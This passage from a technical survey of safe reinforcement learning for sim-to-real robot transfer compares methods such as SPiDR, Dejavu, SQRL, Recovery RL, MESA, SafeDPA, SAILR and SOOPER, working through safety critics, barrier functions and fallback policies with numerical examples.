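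A simpler remedy is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. As and colleagues tried this on the real car with budgets of 7.5 and zero. The real cost fell but stayed over the limit, partly because the training algorithm could not find a policy that met a budget of zero even in simulation. A smaller budget also adds the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR can concentrate it where the simulators' predictions differ.

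These results depend on a good choice of $\lambda$. As and colleagues first use simulation to find values that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then start with the largest value on the real robot and lower it until the real cost is close to the budget. A large enough first value can make the first deployment safe, as they claim. But if they then lower it too far, the robot exceeds its budget during a real test. In a simulated cart-and-pole task, a single value kept the cost within budget for every size of mismatch they tried, so the choice may not always need to be precise.

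### Should the penalty depend on danger?

SPiDR penalises disagreement between simulators about where the robot will be, even when that disagreement poses no danger. If three simulators place a car at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres, their 0.4-metre spread adds as much to the penalty in an empty car park as beside a wall. The policy may therefore avoid places that are harmless but hard to simulate.

RAMU, the method introduced in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023), considers a range of possible dynamics and gives more weight to those that lead to higher costs or lower rewards. In the empty car park, all three predictions lead to the same future cost, so their disagreement has no effect. Beside the wall, the prediction that ends closest to it gets extra weight. Queeney and Benosman prove that this weighting is equivalent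 to preparing for the worst distribution over dynamics within a certain set, but training doesn't require a search for that distribution.

A stricter approach is to prepare for the worst individual dynamics. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compares a method of this kind with RAMU. The stricter method stayed safe in 87% of test environments and RAMU in 80%, but RAMU earned slightly more reward.

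In simulations by As and colleagues, RAMU and SPiDR performed similarly on the walking and cart tasks, but SPiDR did much better on the race car. The difference was larger on the real Go1, where SPiDR completed every trial without falling, while RAMU followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. This is weak evidence against RAMU's treatment of risk, because RAMU ran with its default settings and collected its training data from one simulator, without domain randomization. As and colleagues think this is the main reason it failed and suggest that combining the two methods might work better.

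Other recent work tries to establish that a trained policy is safe before deployment. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that earlier guarantees of safe transfer required the safety-related dynamics to stay the same. They first make the agent robust in a controlled environment, then prove safe transfer under a weaker assumption. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) gradually enlarges the region of conditions in which a policy is safe and verifies the policy statistically. Its experiments on a physical cart-and-pole system and quadrotor suggest that policies with a larger safe region transfer better.

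Passing checks in simulation doesn't guarantee that a policy will be safe on real hardware. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a real robot arm can keep placing objects accurately while exceeding its force limits, so success at the task is poor evidence that the safety assumptions also transferred.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use real data instead. They object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and not to the particular policy in the particular environment. Their method, Dejavu, needs a *baseline policy* that is already operating safely in the target environment. It estimates the cost of a new candidate from the baseline's recorded runs by weighting the cost at step $t$ by

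$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the candidate and $\pi$ the baseline. If the candidate would have been twice as likely to take the recorded actions, the cost counts double. Dejavu deploys the candidate only when an upper confidence bound on its expected cost is below the limit. With the settings in the experiments, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy is at most 10% over an unlimited series of updates. A bad simulator makes the test slower to pass but doesn't weaken this guarantee.

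Tangri and Calliess compared the methods on three simulated benchmarks, using deliberately optimistic training simulators and 20 random seeds. SPiDR and Dejavu both stayed safe, and Dejavu earned more reward. SPiDR also needed a penalty tuned to each target environment. But SPiDR used no target data, while Dejavu was allowed 10 million steps in two of the tasks and 1 million in the third. At 50 steps a second, 10 million steps would take a real robot about 56 hours. Dejavu also can't help on the first day in a new building, when no policy has yet proved safe there. A policy trained with SPiDR could run at first and later serve as Dejavu's baseline.

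### The price of caution that never relaxes

A fixed policy has to be safe in the worst environment its designers considered, even if the real one is much easier. Suppose a robot car can see 10 metres of clear road and must always be able to stop within that distance. Its designers expect it to need between 8 and 12 metres to stop from 36 km/h. If it needs 8 metres, it can safely drive at 40 km/h, but if it needs 12, it can only drive at 33 km/h. A policy with no information about the brakes has to drive at 33 km/h. If the designers also allow for ice, on which stopping from 36 km/h takes 30 metres, the policy has to drive at 21 km/h even on dry roads.

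Caution may reduce reward only slightly when the simulators cover a narrow range, as EPOpt's 5% loss suggests, and on the race car it even increased the reward. The loss grows as designers add rarer dangers to the training set. Han and Feng argue that methods without adaptation usually either lose performance or leave some risk when the real dynamics contain unmodelled effects. If the simulators disagree too much, there may be no policy that meets SPiDR's penalised budget. In that case, As and colleagues see no way forward except a better simulator or safe learning on the real system.

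A policy with a memory can change its behaviour even when its weights are fixed. It could detect that its brakes are good and speed up, as Peng and colleagues' robot arm adjusted to its own dynamics. SPiDR's main analysis covers policies that respond only to the current state, though As and colleagues say that it extends to policies with a memory. However, a policy with a memory can make only the adjustments it learned in simulation.

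EPOpt can also adapt after each run in the target environment by updating its distribution over simulators and retraining the policy. In one test, the target hopper's mass and friction were far from the values most likely under the initial distribution. After five runs, the policy could hop for a full episode, and after 11 it performed well. A standard algorithm starting from scratch would need more than 20,000 runs to match it. Rajeswaran and colleagues measured the return in EPOpt's runs and did not count the falls, so the result shows that a robust policy can adapt quickly but not that it can do so safely.

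## Can a check on each action keep an adapting policy safe?

A policy trained to be cautious in simulation can't correct the simulator's errors once it is on the robot. Another approach lets the policy keep learning in the target environment, but a safety filter checks each action just before the robot carries it out and replaces any that look too dangerous. One such filter roughly halved the failures in Daneshmand and colleagues' tests with a four-legged robot.

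The check has to predict the outcome of an action. It can learn from recorded failures which actions tend to end badly, or it can use a model of the dynamics to predict the next state and test whether that state is safe. The difference matters in a new environment, where a robot can learn how it moves by driving around an empty floor but can't collect examples of failure without failing.

### A learned estimate of the risk ahead

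A *safety critic* is a network that estimates the chance of a failure, now or later, if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Let $c(s,a)$ be the chance that the action causes a failure at once. The estimate should satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \left(1-c(s,a)\right)\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the policy's action there, and the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives later failures less weight. The factor $1-c(s,a)$ appears because a failure ends the episode, so later risks count only if the agent survives this step.

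Suppose an action carries an immediate risk of 0.02, the risk from the next state onwards is 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The critic's value is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.108. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 rejects the action, even though its immediate risk is well below the threshold.

Each step in the training data is labelled 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Training moves the network's estimate towards the right-hand side of the equation, which uses the network's own current estimate for the next state. Information about a crash therefore spreads backwards, first to the action just before it and then to earlier ones.

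Because of the discount factor, the value depends on how soon a failure would occur as well as how likely it is. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, used a default discount factor of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1. With these settings, the filter rejects an action if a certain failure is six steps away (a value of 0.118) but accepts it if the failure is seven steps away (0.082).

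A small risk that persists can also pass the check. If an agent has a 3% chance of falling at every step, each action's value under the same settings is 0.03/(1 − 0.97 × 0.7), or about 0.093. Every action passes, yet the chance of a fall within 100 steps is 95%.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recovery RL* that without discounting, the critic's value would be the true probability of a failure. But they also found that a discount factor too close to 1 spread high values over so much of the state space that the critic could hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. In practice, the discount factor and the threshold need to be tuned together, and a threshold of 0.1 doesn't mean a 10% risk per episode.

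### Taking the critic to a new task

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL, has the same two phases as cautious adaptation. The policy and the critic first learn together in an environment where failures do no harm. The policy then learns a new task in the target environment while the critic checks its actions.

A critic's risk estimate for an action depends on how the agent is assumed to behave afterward, which is determined by the training data. Early in training, the policy often falls soon after even a careful step, so a critic trained on all of this data would overestimate the risk of that step. SQRL mostly avoids this problem by training the critic on recent runs in which the filter was active. In these runs, the agent also favors actions with an estimated risk just below the threshold, which gives the critic more data about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

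In the target environment, the policy proposes several actions and the filter discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold. The agent chooses among the rest, favouring those most probable under its policy. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The training objective also penalises the policy for proposing actions above the threshold, so the filter should need to intervene less often over time.

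Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses in the target environment keeps its discounted chance of failure below the threshold. The proof needs four assumptions:

- The critic is exactly right for every state and action that the agent has experienced.
- The pretraining data cover every state and action that occurs later.
- Every safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state.
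- If an action can cause a failure at once, it does so with a probability above the threshold.

The last assumption excludes small risks. With a threshold of 0.1, it doesn't allow for actions like the one in the example above, which has a 2% chance of causing an immediate fall. The assumption about the critic is also a problem if the dynamics change. SQRL defines the critic by the dynamics of the pretraining environment, so a critic that is perfect there can be badly wrong on a more slippery floor, even in familiar states. The pseudocode for learning in the target environment updates the policy but not the critic. Srinivasan and colleagues use the assumptions only for the proof and don't claim that they held in the experiments.

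SQRL was tested on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent with noisy movements could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer, safer route around them. It fell in about 1% of cases while learning. In the second, a four-legged robot called Minitaur had to run at 0.4 metres per second after pretraining at 0.3. It fell about 5% of the time with SQRL, and about three times as often with the same learning algorithm without a critic. In the third, a robotic hand had to turn a cube further than it had in pretraining. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but it performed the task better with the algorithm without a critic.

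These failure rates are for new tasks with unchanged dynamics. Only two variants of the Minitaur task changed the physics. One raised foot friction by 25%, and the other randomised the friction and the masses of the body and legs. Srinivasan and colleagues think the results suggest that SQRL could help with the sim-to-real gap, though a 25% increase in friction is fairly mild.

The threshold controlled how cautious the agent was. At 0.05 the agent went around the lava, and at 0.2 it took the direct route between the pits. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned the threshold and the discount factor during pretraining because they considered tuning on the target task unsafe. This is more realistic than choosing settings by their results in the test environments, as was done for CARL's voting threshold. However, the best threshold for one set of dynamics may not be the best for another.

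### Handing control to a recovery policy

SQRL asks one policy to pursue the task and avoid danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that these goals often conflict and give them to two separate policies. In their method, Recovery RL, the *task policy* maximises reward and ignores safety. The *recovery policy* minimises the critic's estimate of risk. At each step, the agent chooses

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \epsilon_{\text{risk}}, \\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

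A switch of this kind can interfere with the task policy's training. Suppose the task policy proposes driving towards a wall, and the recovery policy turns the robot away instead. If the agent records only the action it carried out, the task policy gets no feedback on its own proposal and may keep making it. Recovery RL therefore records the result under the *proposed* action. The task policy is then trained as if driving at the wall made the robot turn away, which earns little reward. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task in one of the simulated tests.

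The recovery policy can be a neural network or a planner. The planner version uses PETS, which CARL is also built on, and looks for plans that minimize the critic's estimate. It did much better than the network on the harder manipulation tasks, perhaps because planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

Recovery RL gives the agent recorded examples of failure before it starts to learn the task. For a real surgical robot arm, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these by steering the arm towards the nearest obstacle from various starting points, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained a violation. In a simulated task where a gripper had to lift one block without toppling the others, 363 of 20,000 steps did. Supervised accidents can be much less harmful than uncontrolled ones, but these happen in the same environment where the robot will later work. The researchers tested Recovery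 RL on learning a task in that environment, not on adapting to new dynamics.

The main measure was the ratio of successes to violations, with 1 added to each count. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and about 3 times as high on the real arm, where each method had only three runs. A ratio is an awkward measure of safety because more successes can make up for more failures. A robot with 199 successes and 19 collisions scores 10, while one with 49 successes and 5 collisions scores 8.3. Separate plots of the violations are more reassuring, since they show Recovery RL among the safest methods in every simulated task.

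Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was in control when a violation occurred. In the block-lifting task, it was in control for at least 95% of violations. The critic had detected the danger in those cases, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't avoid the violation. They suggest that a robot could call a human at such moments. On the real arm, however, the recovery policy wasn't in control during any of the violations. The critic had failed to detect the danger each time, so the robot would not have called for help.

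### A critic that can relearn quickly

Risk is harder for the critic to estimate when the dynamics change. Like CARL's networks, a critic trained on robots with different disabled joints learns the average risk across them, which may be wrong for each robot.

Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, use meta-learning to address this, as Nagabandi and colleagues did for a dynamics model. For each training environment $i$, MESA takes one step to reduce the critic's error $L_i$ on data from that environment:

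$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha\nabla_\psi L_i(\psi).$$

It then adjusts the starting weights $\psi$ to minimize the total error *after* these steps, $\sum_i L_i(\psi_i')$. The resulting critic may not be accurate for any particular robot, but it needs only a small correction to become accurate.

MESA first meta-trains the critic on recorded data from several environments. It then uses a smaller set of data from the target environment to correct the critic and train a recovery policy. Finally, the agent learns its task in the target environment using Recovery RL's switching rule, while the critic and both policies continue to learn. The training data contain many failures, so the critic starts out pessimistic and becomes less so as data on the new policy accumulate.

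All of MESA's tests involve new dynamics, unlike most tests of SQRL and Recovery RL. Two are navigation tasks in which the agent's response to its controls changes. The others use a cartpole with a longer pole, and a half-cheetah and a simulated four-legged "ant", each with a disabled joint. Each result is an average over five runs. MESA cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods, with the clearest gains on the half-cheetah and the ant. In the navigation tasks, it was only slightly better than a critic trained on pooled data, and on cartpole it was about level with other methods. The cartpole test used a pole length of 1.0, well below the lengths at which CARL failed in every episode.

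MESA also had fewer violations than the pooled critic under a change that was not in its training data. It was trained on joints with no power and tested on joints that kept 50% to 95% of their power.

However, the counts leave out the failures in the data that MESA uses to correct its critic. A random policy collected these data over 40,000 steps in each target environment, with 2,400 violations on the half-cheetah and 11,200 on the ant. Episodes continued after a violation, so one fall can account for many of these violations. Even so, a measure of cautious adaptation that starts with the first step in the target environment would have to include these violations.

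Luo and colleagues suggest that accident logs from earlier deployments could supply such data. This is plausible for a fleet in which several robots develop the same fault, but not for the first robot to develop it. The method performed almost as well with a quarter of the half-cheetah data (ten episodes) as with the full set, though those ten episodes would still contain about 600 violations if the rate were the same as in the full set. With an eighth of the data, performance began to drop.

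The missing failures also complicate the comparison with CARL. In Luo and colleagues' tests, CARL did best in one navigation task. With the half-cheetah and the ant, it made little progress and was generally safe as a result. They attribute the lack of progress to CARL's planner, though CARL (State) earned the highest reward on the half-cheetah in Zhang and colleagues' tests. CARL also starts with no data from the target environment, whereas MESA starts with thousands of violations recorded in it.

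| | SQRL | Recovery RL | MESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes in the target | mainly the task; the physics in two Minitaur variants | the task | the dynamics |
| Reported failures | about 1% in navigation, 5% on Minitaur | success-to-violation ratio 2–20 times the next best in simulation, 3 times on a real arm | up to half as many violations as earlier methods |
| Violations in target data collected beforehand | none | 363 of 20,000 steps (blocks), 649 of 6,000 (real arm) | 2,400 of 40,000 steps (half-cheetah), 11,200 of 40,000 (ant) |

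### Predicting the next state instead

A filter based on a dynamics model needs no examples of failure. If designers can describe the unsafe region directly, for instance as everything within a certain distance of a wall, the filter only has to predict whether the next state will be inside it. But the model has to be accurate in an environment the robot has never seen.

*Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced SafeDPA, which adapts the model with a technique from RMA, a system for four-legged robots. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), who developed RMA, wanted a robot to adjust to new ground in a fraction of a second, because even a few minutes of walking with a bad policy could damage it. Like Queeney and colleagues' later method, RMA gives the policy a summary $z$ of the physical conditions. An *adaptation module* estimates $z$ from the last half-second of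 states and actions.

The module trains on runs in which the policy relies on the module's own early, inaccurate estimates. Otherwise its training data would contain only smooth walking, without the stumbles that follow a wrong estimate. The finished system worked on a real robot without further training. The robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial, but it succeeded in only 70% of trials on a flight of steps along a hiking trail. Kumar and colleagues did not add a safety filter, so the robot avoids falls only because falling reduces its reward.

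SafeDPA combines RMA's adaptation module with a model and a filter, in four phases:

1. *Learn a model and a policy in simulation.* A randomly acting agent collects data while physical conditions, such as the drag on a car, keep changing. One network compresses these conditions into $z$, and others learn to predict the next state from the current state, $z$ and the action. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy that also receives $z$.
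2. *Learn to estimate $z$.* The adaptation module learns to do this from recent history, as in RMA.
3. *Correct the model with real data.* The robot collects a small data set in the real world, which serves to fine-tune both the model and the adaptation module.
4. *Deploy with a filter.* The filter uses the corrected model to check each action and changes it if necessary.

RMA's summary $z$ contains whatever helps the policy earn reward. Xiao and colleagues found that this was not enough to predict the dynamics accurately, so in SafeDPA they changed RMA to learn $z$ together with the dynamics model, before training the policy.

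### How close to the wall may the car go?

The filter relies on a *control barrier function*, $h(x)$, which is positive in states that count as safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. For a car in front of a wall, $h$ could be the distance to the wall in metres. The filter requires

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \eta < 1,$$

so the car may use up at most a fraction $\eta$ of its remaining distance in one step. If $\eta$ is 0.5, a car at 2 metres may move to 1 metre, then to 0.5, then to 0.25, but never to zero. A smaller $\eta$ makes it slow down earlier.

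Since the model's predictions contain errors, SafeDPA adds a safety margin $\varepsilon$. It looks for the allowed action closest to the policy's proposal $a^{\pi}$:

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \|a-a^{\pi}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(\hat x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t)+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat x_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the robot can carry out. This is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints. The constraint is linear because SafeDPA chooses a linear $h$ and a model of the form

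$$\hat x_{t+1} = f(x_t,z_t) + g(x_t,z_t)\,a_t,$$

in which doubling the action doubles its effect. A computer can solve such problems very quickly. The small car in Xiao and colleagues' experiments had to choose a new action every 0.05 seconds.

Suppose the car is 2 metres from the wall, with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Its predicted distance after the next step must then be at least 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 = 1.2 metres. The filter allows an action that would leave the car at 1.5 metres, but replaces one that would leave it at 0.9 metres with the most similar action that leaves it at 1.2.

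The margin protects the car as long as the model is wrong by no more than 20 centimetres. A car predicted to be 1.2 metres from the wall is then at least 1 metre away, so it still has at least half its original distance. But if the model overestimates the distance by 50 centimetres at every step, and the car always goes as close as the filter allows, the car ends the first step at 0.7 metres and the second at 0.05, then hits the wall on the third.

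Distance alone is not always an adequate barrier function. A car at 36 km/h on the icy road from the earlier example needs 30 metres to stop. At 15 metres from a wall, its distance is still positive, but the quadratic program cannot find an action that prevents a collision because none exists. A valid barrier function must already treat this state as unsafe, so it must account for speed and braking as well as position.

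### A strict guarantee and a small car

Xiao and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the robot in the safe region at every future step if the margin is large enough. When $h$ is the distance to a wall, the condition is

$$\varepsilon > \epsilon_f + \epsilon_g A + \epsilon_z(L_f+\hat L_f) + \epsilon_z A(L_g+\hat L_g).$$

Here $\epsilon_f$, $\epsilon_g$ and $\epsilon_z$ are upper limits on the errors in the model's $f$, the model's $g$ and the estimate of $z$, and $A$ is the size of the largest action. The $L$ terms are upper limits on how strongly a change in $z$ can affect the real and the learned dynamics. For example, if each of the four terms is 5 centimetres, any margin above 20 centimetres is enough. The margin has a plus sign in the paper's quadratic program and a minus sign in its theorem, but only the plus sign makes the constraint stricter, as the argument requires.

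This guarantee is much stronger than SQRL's because it rules out failures altogether. But it holds only if the error limits apply to every state, action and environment, and the filter can always find an acceptable action. Xiao and colleagues say exact error limits are hard to obtain, and suggest estimating the margin statistically from the real data collected in phase 3. In their experiment, a car collected those data while driving in circles with nothing attached, so the data give little information about the model's errors when the car drags something heavy.

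In simulation, SafeDPA kept a pendulum upright without a safety violation in wind from every direction. A filter that did not adapt, and instead used a single model trained on all wind directions, was safe in only some of them. In a simulated navigation task with an outside force pushing the robot, SafeDPA had a safety rate of 97.5%.

In the real-world test, a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It towed a cardboard box, a chair, or nothing. Neither the box nor the chair had appeared in simulation or in the real-world data. Xiao and colleagues compared SafeDPA with a version that skipped the fine-tuning in phase 3, and with a version of RMA trained with a penalty for collisions.

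| Safety rate | Box | Chair | Nothing attached | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPA | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| SafeDPA without fine-tuning | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| RMA with a penalty | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

SafeDPA's average rate is about 2.65 times that of RMA with a penalty. The abstract claims a 300% increase, which would mean four times the rate, but only the chair result is that large. The improvement looks greater when measured by failures, since the average share of unsafe outcomes fell from 67% to 12%. The paper doesn't state how many trials these rates are based on, so it is hard to know how much individual results differ by chance.

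If the theorem's conditions had held, the safety rate would be 1.00 in every column, so at least one of them must have failed, or the margin was too small. The rate was lowest for the car with nothing attached, even though the car had collected its real data that way. This is possibly because a car without a load moves faster and has less time to react, but the paper doesn't investigate this. If 0.75 is the share of runs without a collision, the chance of ten such runs in a row is about 6%.

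The value of the real data is much clearer. Fine-tuning raised the average safety rate from 0.50 to 0.88 and made the model's predictions about ten times as accurate. The original model had overestimated how far the car would travel. The real data set had about 20,000 steps, 0.1% of the size of the simulated one, and would take roughly 17 minutes to record at the car's normal control rate. The car collected all of it on open ground with no obstacles. MESA also improved with data from the target environment, but its data contained thousands of violations.

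### Adapting the barrier as well as the model

SafeDPA adapts its model to new dynamics but uses a simple barrier function that designers choose in advance. *Domain Adaptive Safety Filters via Deep Operator Learning* (Manda, Chen and Fazlyab, 2024) addresses the opposite case, in which the dynamics are known but the obstacles change. A barrier function learned for one arrangement of obstacles may be invalid for another, and training a new one each time would be too slow for a moving robot. The method instead trains a single network that takes the state $x$ and a description $e$ of the environment, such as the obstacles' positions and sizes, and outputs a barrier function for that environment.

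One of their examples is a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. It may be safe 1 metre from an obstacle if it is facing away, but certain to hit it if it is facing towards it. The barrier function therefore has to be lower than a simple measure of distance, by an amount that depends on the direction of travel. Manda and colleagues write it as

$$h(x,e) = c(x,e) - \delta(x,e), \qquad \delta(x,e) \ge 0,$$

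where $c$ is positive outside the obstacles and negative inside them, and the network learns $\delta$. Since $\delta$ is never negative, $h$ can't be positive inside an obstacle, however badly the network has learned.

The other requirement is that every state with a positive $h$ must offer an action that keeps the car safe. Training encourages this by penalising violations in a large random sample of states and environments, but the structure of the formula doesn't ensure it, so the network may still be wrong between the sampled points. Training also aims to make the safe region as large as possible, because a filter that rules out too many states would stop the robot from completing its task.

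The tests were simulated navigation tasks, some with moving obstacles, although the derivation assumes stationary ones. A more important limitation for cautious adaptation is that the method assumes the car's dynamics are known exactly, so it could help a familiar robot in an unfamiliar room but not one whose brakes have changed. Combining it with an adaptive model like SafeDPA's seems a natural next step, but the combination would still need a bound on the model's error.

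Some newer filters deal with model errors directly. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addresses conditions outside the model's training data. The method in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) could replace SafeDPA's assumed error limit with one estimated from recent data, though its long-run guarantee doesn't cover the car's first approach to a wall.

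## Can failures be bounded while the policy is still learning?

The safety filters in the previous section check one action at a time, so small risks can add up over an episode. An operator may want to limit the total risk of each episode, starting with the first, while the policy is still changing.

Methods that bound failures during learning need a policy that is already safe in at least part of the environment. Most use it as a *fallback policy*, which takes control when the learning policy becomes too risky. They differ in when they switch to it and in how much they assume about the environment's dynamics.

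### Safe regions that grow with data

Suppose a weak motor has to balance a pendulum upright. It can correct a small tilt, but beyond a certain angle it can't lift the weight and the pendulum falls. A policy's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which the policy always brings the pendulum back upright. As long as every experiment stays inside this region, the pendulum can't fall.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start with a policy that works in a small region and enlarge the region as data come in. They use a *Lyapunov function* $v(x)$, which is zero at the upright position and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the policy lowers $v$ at every step from every state with $v(x) \le c$, all those states belong to the region of attraction. Since the true dynamics are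 unknown, the algorithm learns a model with a mean prediction $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, and requires $v$ to fall even if the model is too optimistic:

$$v(\mu(x,u)) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u) < v(x).$$

Here $u$ is the policy's action, $L_v$ limits how quickly $v$ can change between nearby states, and $\beta$ sets how many standard deviations of error to allow for. The full test adds a small margin because it checks only the points of a grid.

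For example, $v$ might be 10 in the present state, and the model might predict 8 for the next one. If the uncertainty is 3, the true value could be 11, so the present state doesn't qualify as safe. After further measurements reduce the uncertainty to 1, the true value is at most 9 and the state qualifies. The algorithm therefore takes each new measurement where the model is most uncertain, choosing only among actions that keep the pendulum inside the current region. It then updates the policy and computes the largest region that passes the test.

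Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no experiment leaves the true region of attraction. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum, starting from a model with too low a mass and no friction. The safe region grew substantially within 50 measurements, and the pendulum never fell. The proof requires high confidence about all states at once, but the test used a fixed $\beta$ of 2, which gives high confidence only about each state separately.

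The grid makes the method hard to use on robots with many state variables. A pendulum has two, its angle and its speed, so 100 values of each give 10,000 grid points. A robot with 12 variables would need $10^{24}$ points. The method also relies on someone resetting the system at every time step, according to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*.

### Intervening only when the fallback is safer

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, avoid computing a safe region. Their algorithm, SAILR, needs a fallback policy that is safe from the robot's starting position, but not necessarily from anywhere else. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated discounted chance of failure if the agent takes action $a$ and the fallback then takes over, and let $Q(s,\mu)$ be the same chance if the fallback, now written $\mu$, acts at once. SAILR intervenes when

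$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,\mu) > \eta.$$

SQRL and Recovery RL compare an action's risk with a threshold. Suppose that, from the current state, the proposed action has a 45% chance of failing and the fallback has a 50% chance. A 10% limit on risk would reject the action even though the fallback is more dangerous. SAILR would allow the action because it considers how much riskier the action is than the fallback.

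When the fallback takes over, training treats the episode as finished and gives the learning policy a reward of −1. The policy learns to avoid interventions and can eventually run without the fallback. During training, the discounted chance of failure is at most

$$Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\kappa+\eta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $Q(d_0,\mu)$ is the fallback's own estimated risk from the start and $\kappa$ allows for errors in the risk estimates. If $\kappa$ is zero and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a threshold $\eta$ of 0.001 can add 10 percentage points to the fallback's risk. A threshold of 0.01 can add 100 points, at which point the bound guarantees nothing. With $\eta$ at zero and accurate estimates, the agent is as safe as the fallback.

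In simulated robotics tasks, SAILR had only a small fraction as many unsafe training episodes as standard safe learning methods. But its interventions also keep the agent out of states that the best policy might use. Wagener and colleagues prove that the final policy's return falls short of the best policy's by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the chance that the best policy would trigger an intervention, plus an error for imperfect training. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. A 10% chance of intervention can then reduce the return by 20 points, and the theorem does not guarantee that this loss shrinks.

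An agent can gain access to such places by gathering more information. *ActSafe* (As et al., 2024) uses a model with calibrated uncertainty and plans optimistically about the unknown dynamics but pessimistically about safety. The paper proves that the agent stays safe while learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. However, the agent first explores without regard to reward and learns the task afterwards. A delivery robot trained this way might deliver no parcels in its first week while it finds out where it can drive safely.

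### How SOOPER combines exploration with a fallback

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* introduces SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), which earns reward while exploring. As in a CMDP, it limits the expected cost of an episode to a budget $d$.

SOOPER represents its knowledge of the target environment as a set of plausible models. After episode $n$, the data rule out any dynamics $\tilde f$ that differ too much from the learned model's prediction:

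$$\mathcal{F}_n = \left\{\tilde f : |\tilde f-\mu_n| \le \beta_n\sigma_n\right\}.$$

The model's mean prediction is $\mu_n$, and its uncertainty is $\sigma_n$. The agent keeps only the models that have been plausible after every episode so far. If one episode's data suggest that a touch of the brake slows the car by 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second, and the next episode's suggest 0.9 to 1.3, the agent keeps the range 0.9 to 1.2. The initial set of models, $\mathcal{F}_0$, can come from recorded data, or from a simulator and a limit on its error.

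The fallback policy $\hat\pi$ has to meet the budget under every model in $\mathcal{F}_0$, but it can be slow and earn little reward. In the simulated tests with changed dynamics, the researchers trained it with SPiDR.

To decide when to use the fallback, the agent needs its cost under the worst plausible model. Searching the whole set for that model is impractical, so SOOPER uses the mean prediction and adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

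$$\tilde c_n(s,a) = c(s,a)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s,a)\|.$$

The expected discounted total of these costs is

$$Q_n(s,a) = \tilde c_n(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\,\tilde c_n(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\,\tilde c_n(s_2,a_2) + \dots\right].$$

This is the pessimistic cost of taking action $a$ now and following the fallback afterwards. With a large enough $\lambda$, it is at least as high as the cost under any plausible model.

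The value of $\lambda$ in the proof can be very large. Its formula contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the number of state variables, $\beta$ and the inverse of the noise in the dynamics. If costs are at most 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, the state has nine variables, $\beta$ is 2 and the noise is 0.1, $\lambda$ is 7,920. An uncertainty of only 0.01 at a single step would then add 79 to the estimated cost, nearly eight times a budget of 10. In the experiments, the researchers choose $\lambda$ themselves. On a simulated cartpole task, raising it made the agent stay within its budget more consistently but earn less reward.

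### Working the switching rule

At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode, $c_{<t}$, to the pessimistic future cost of the proposed action. The learning policy may act if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

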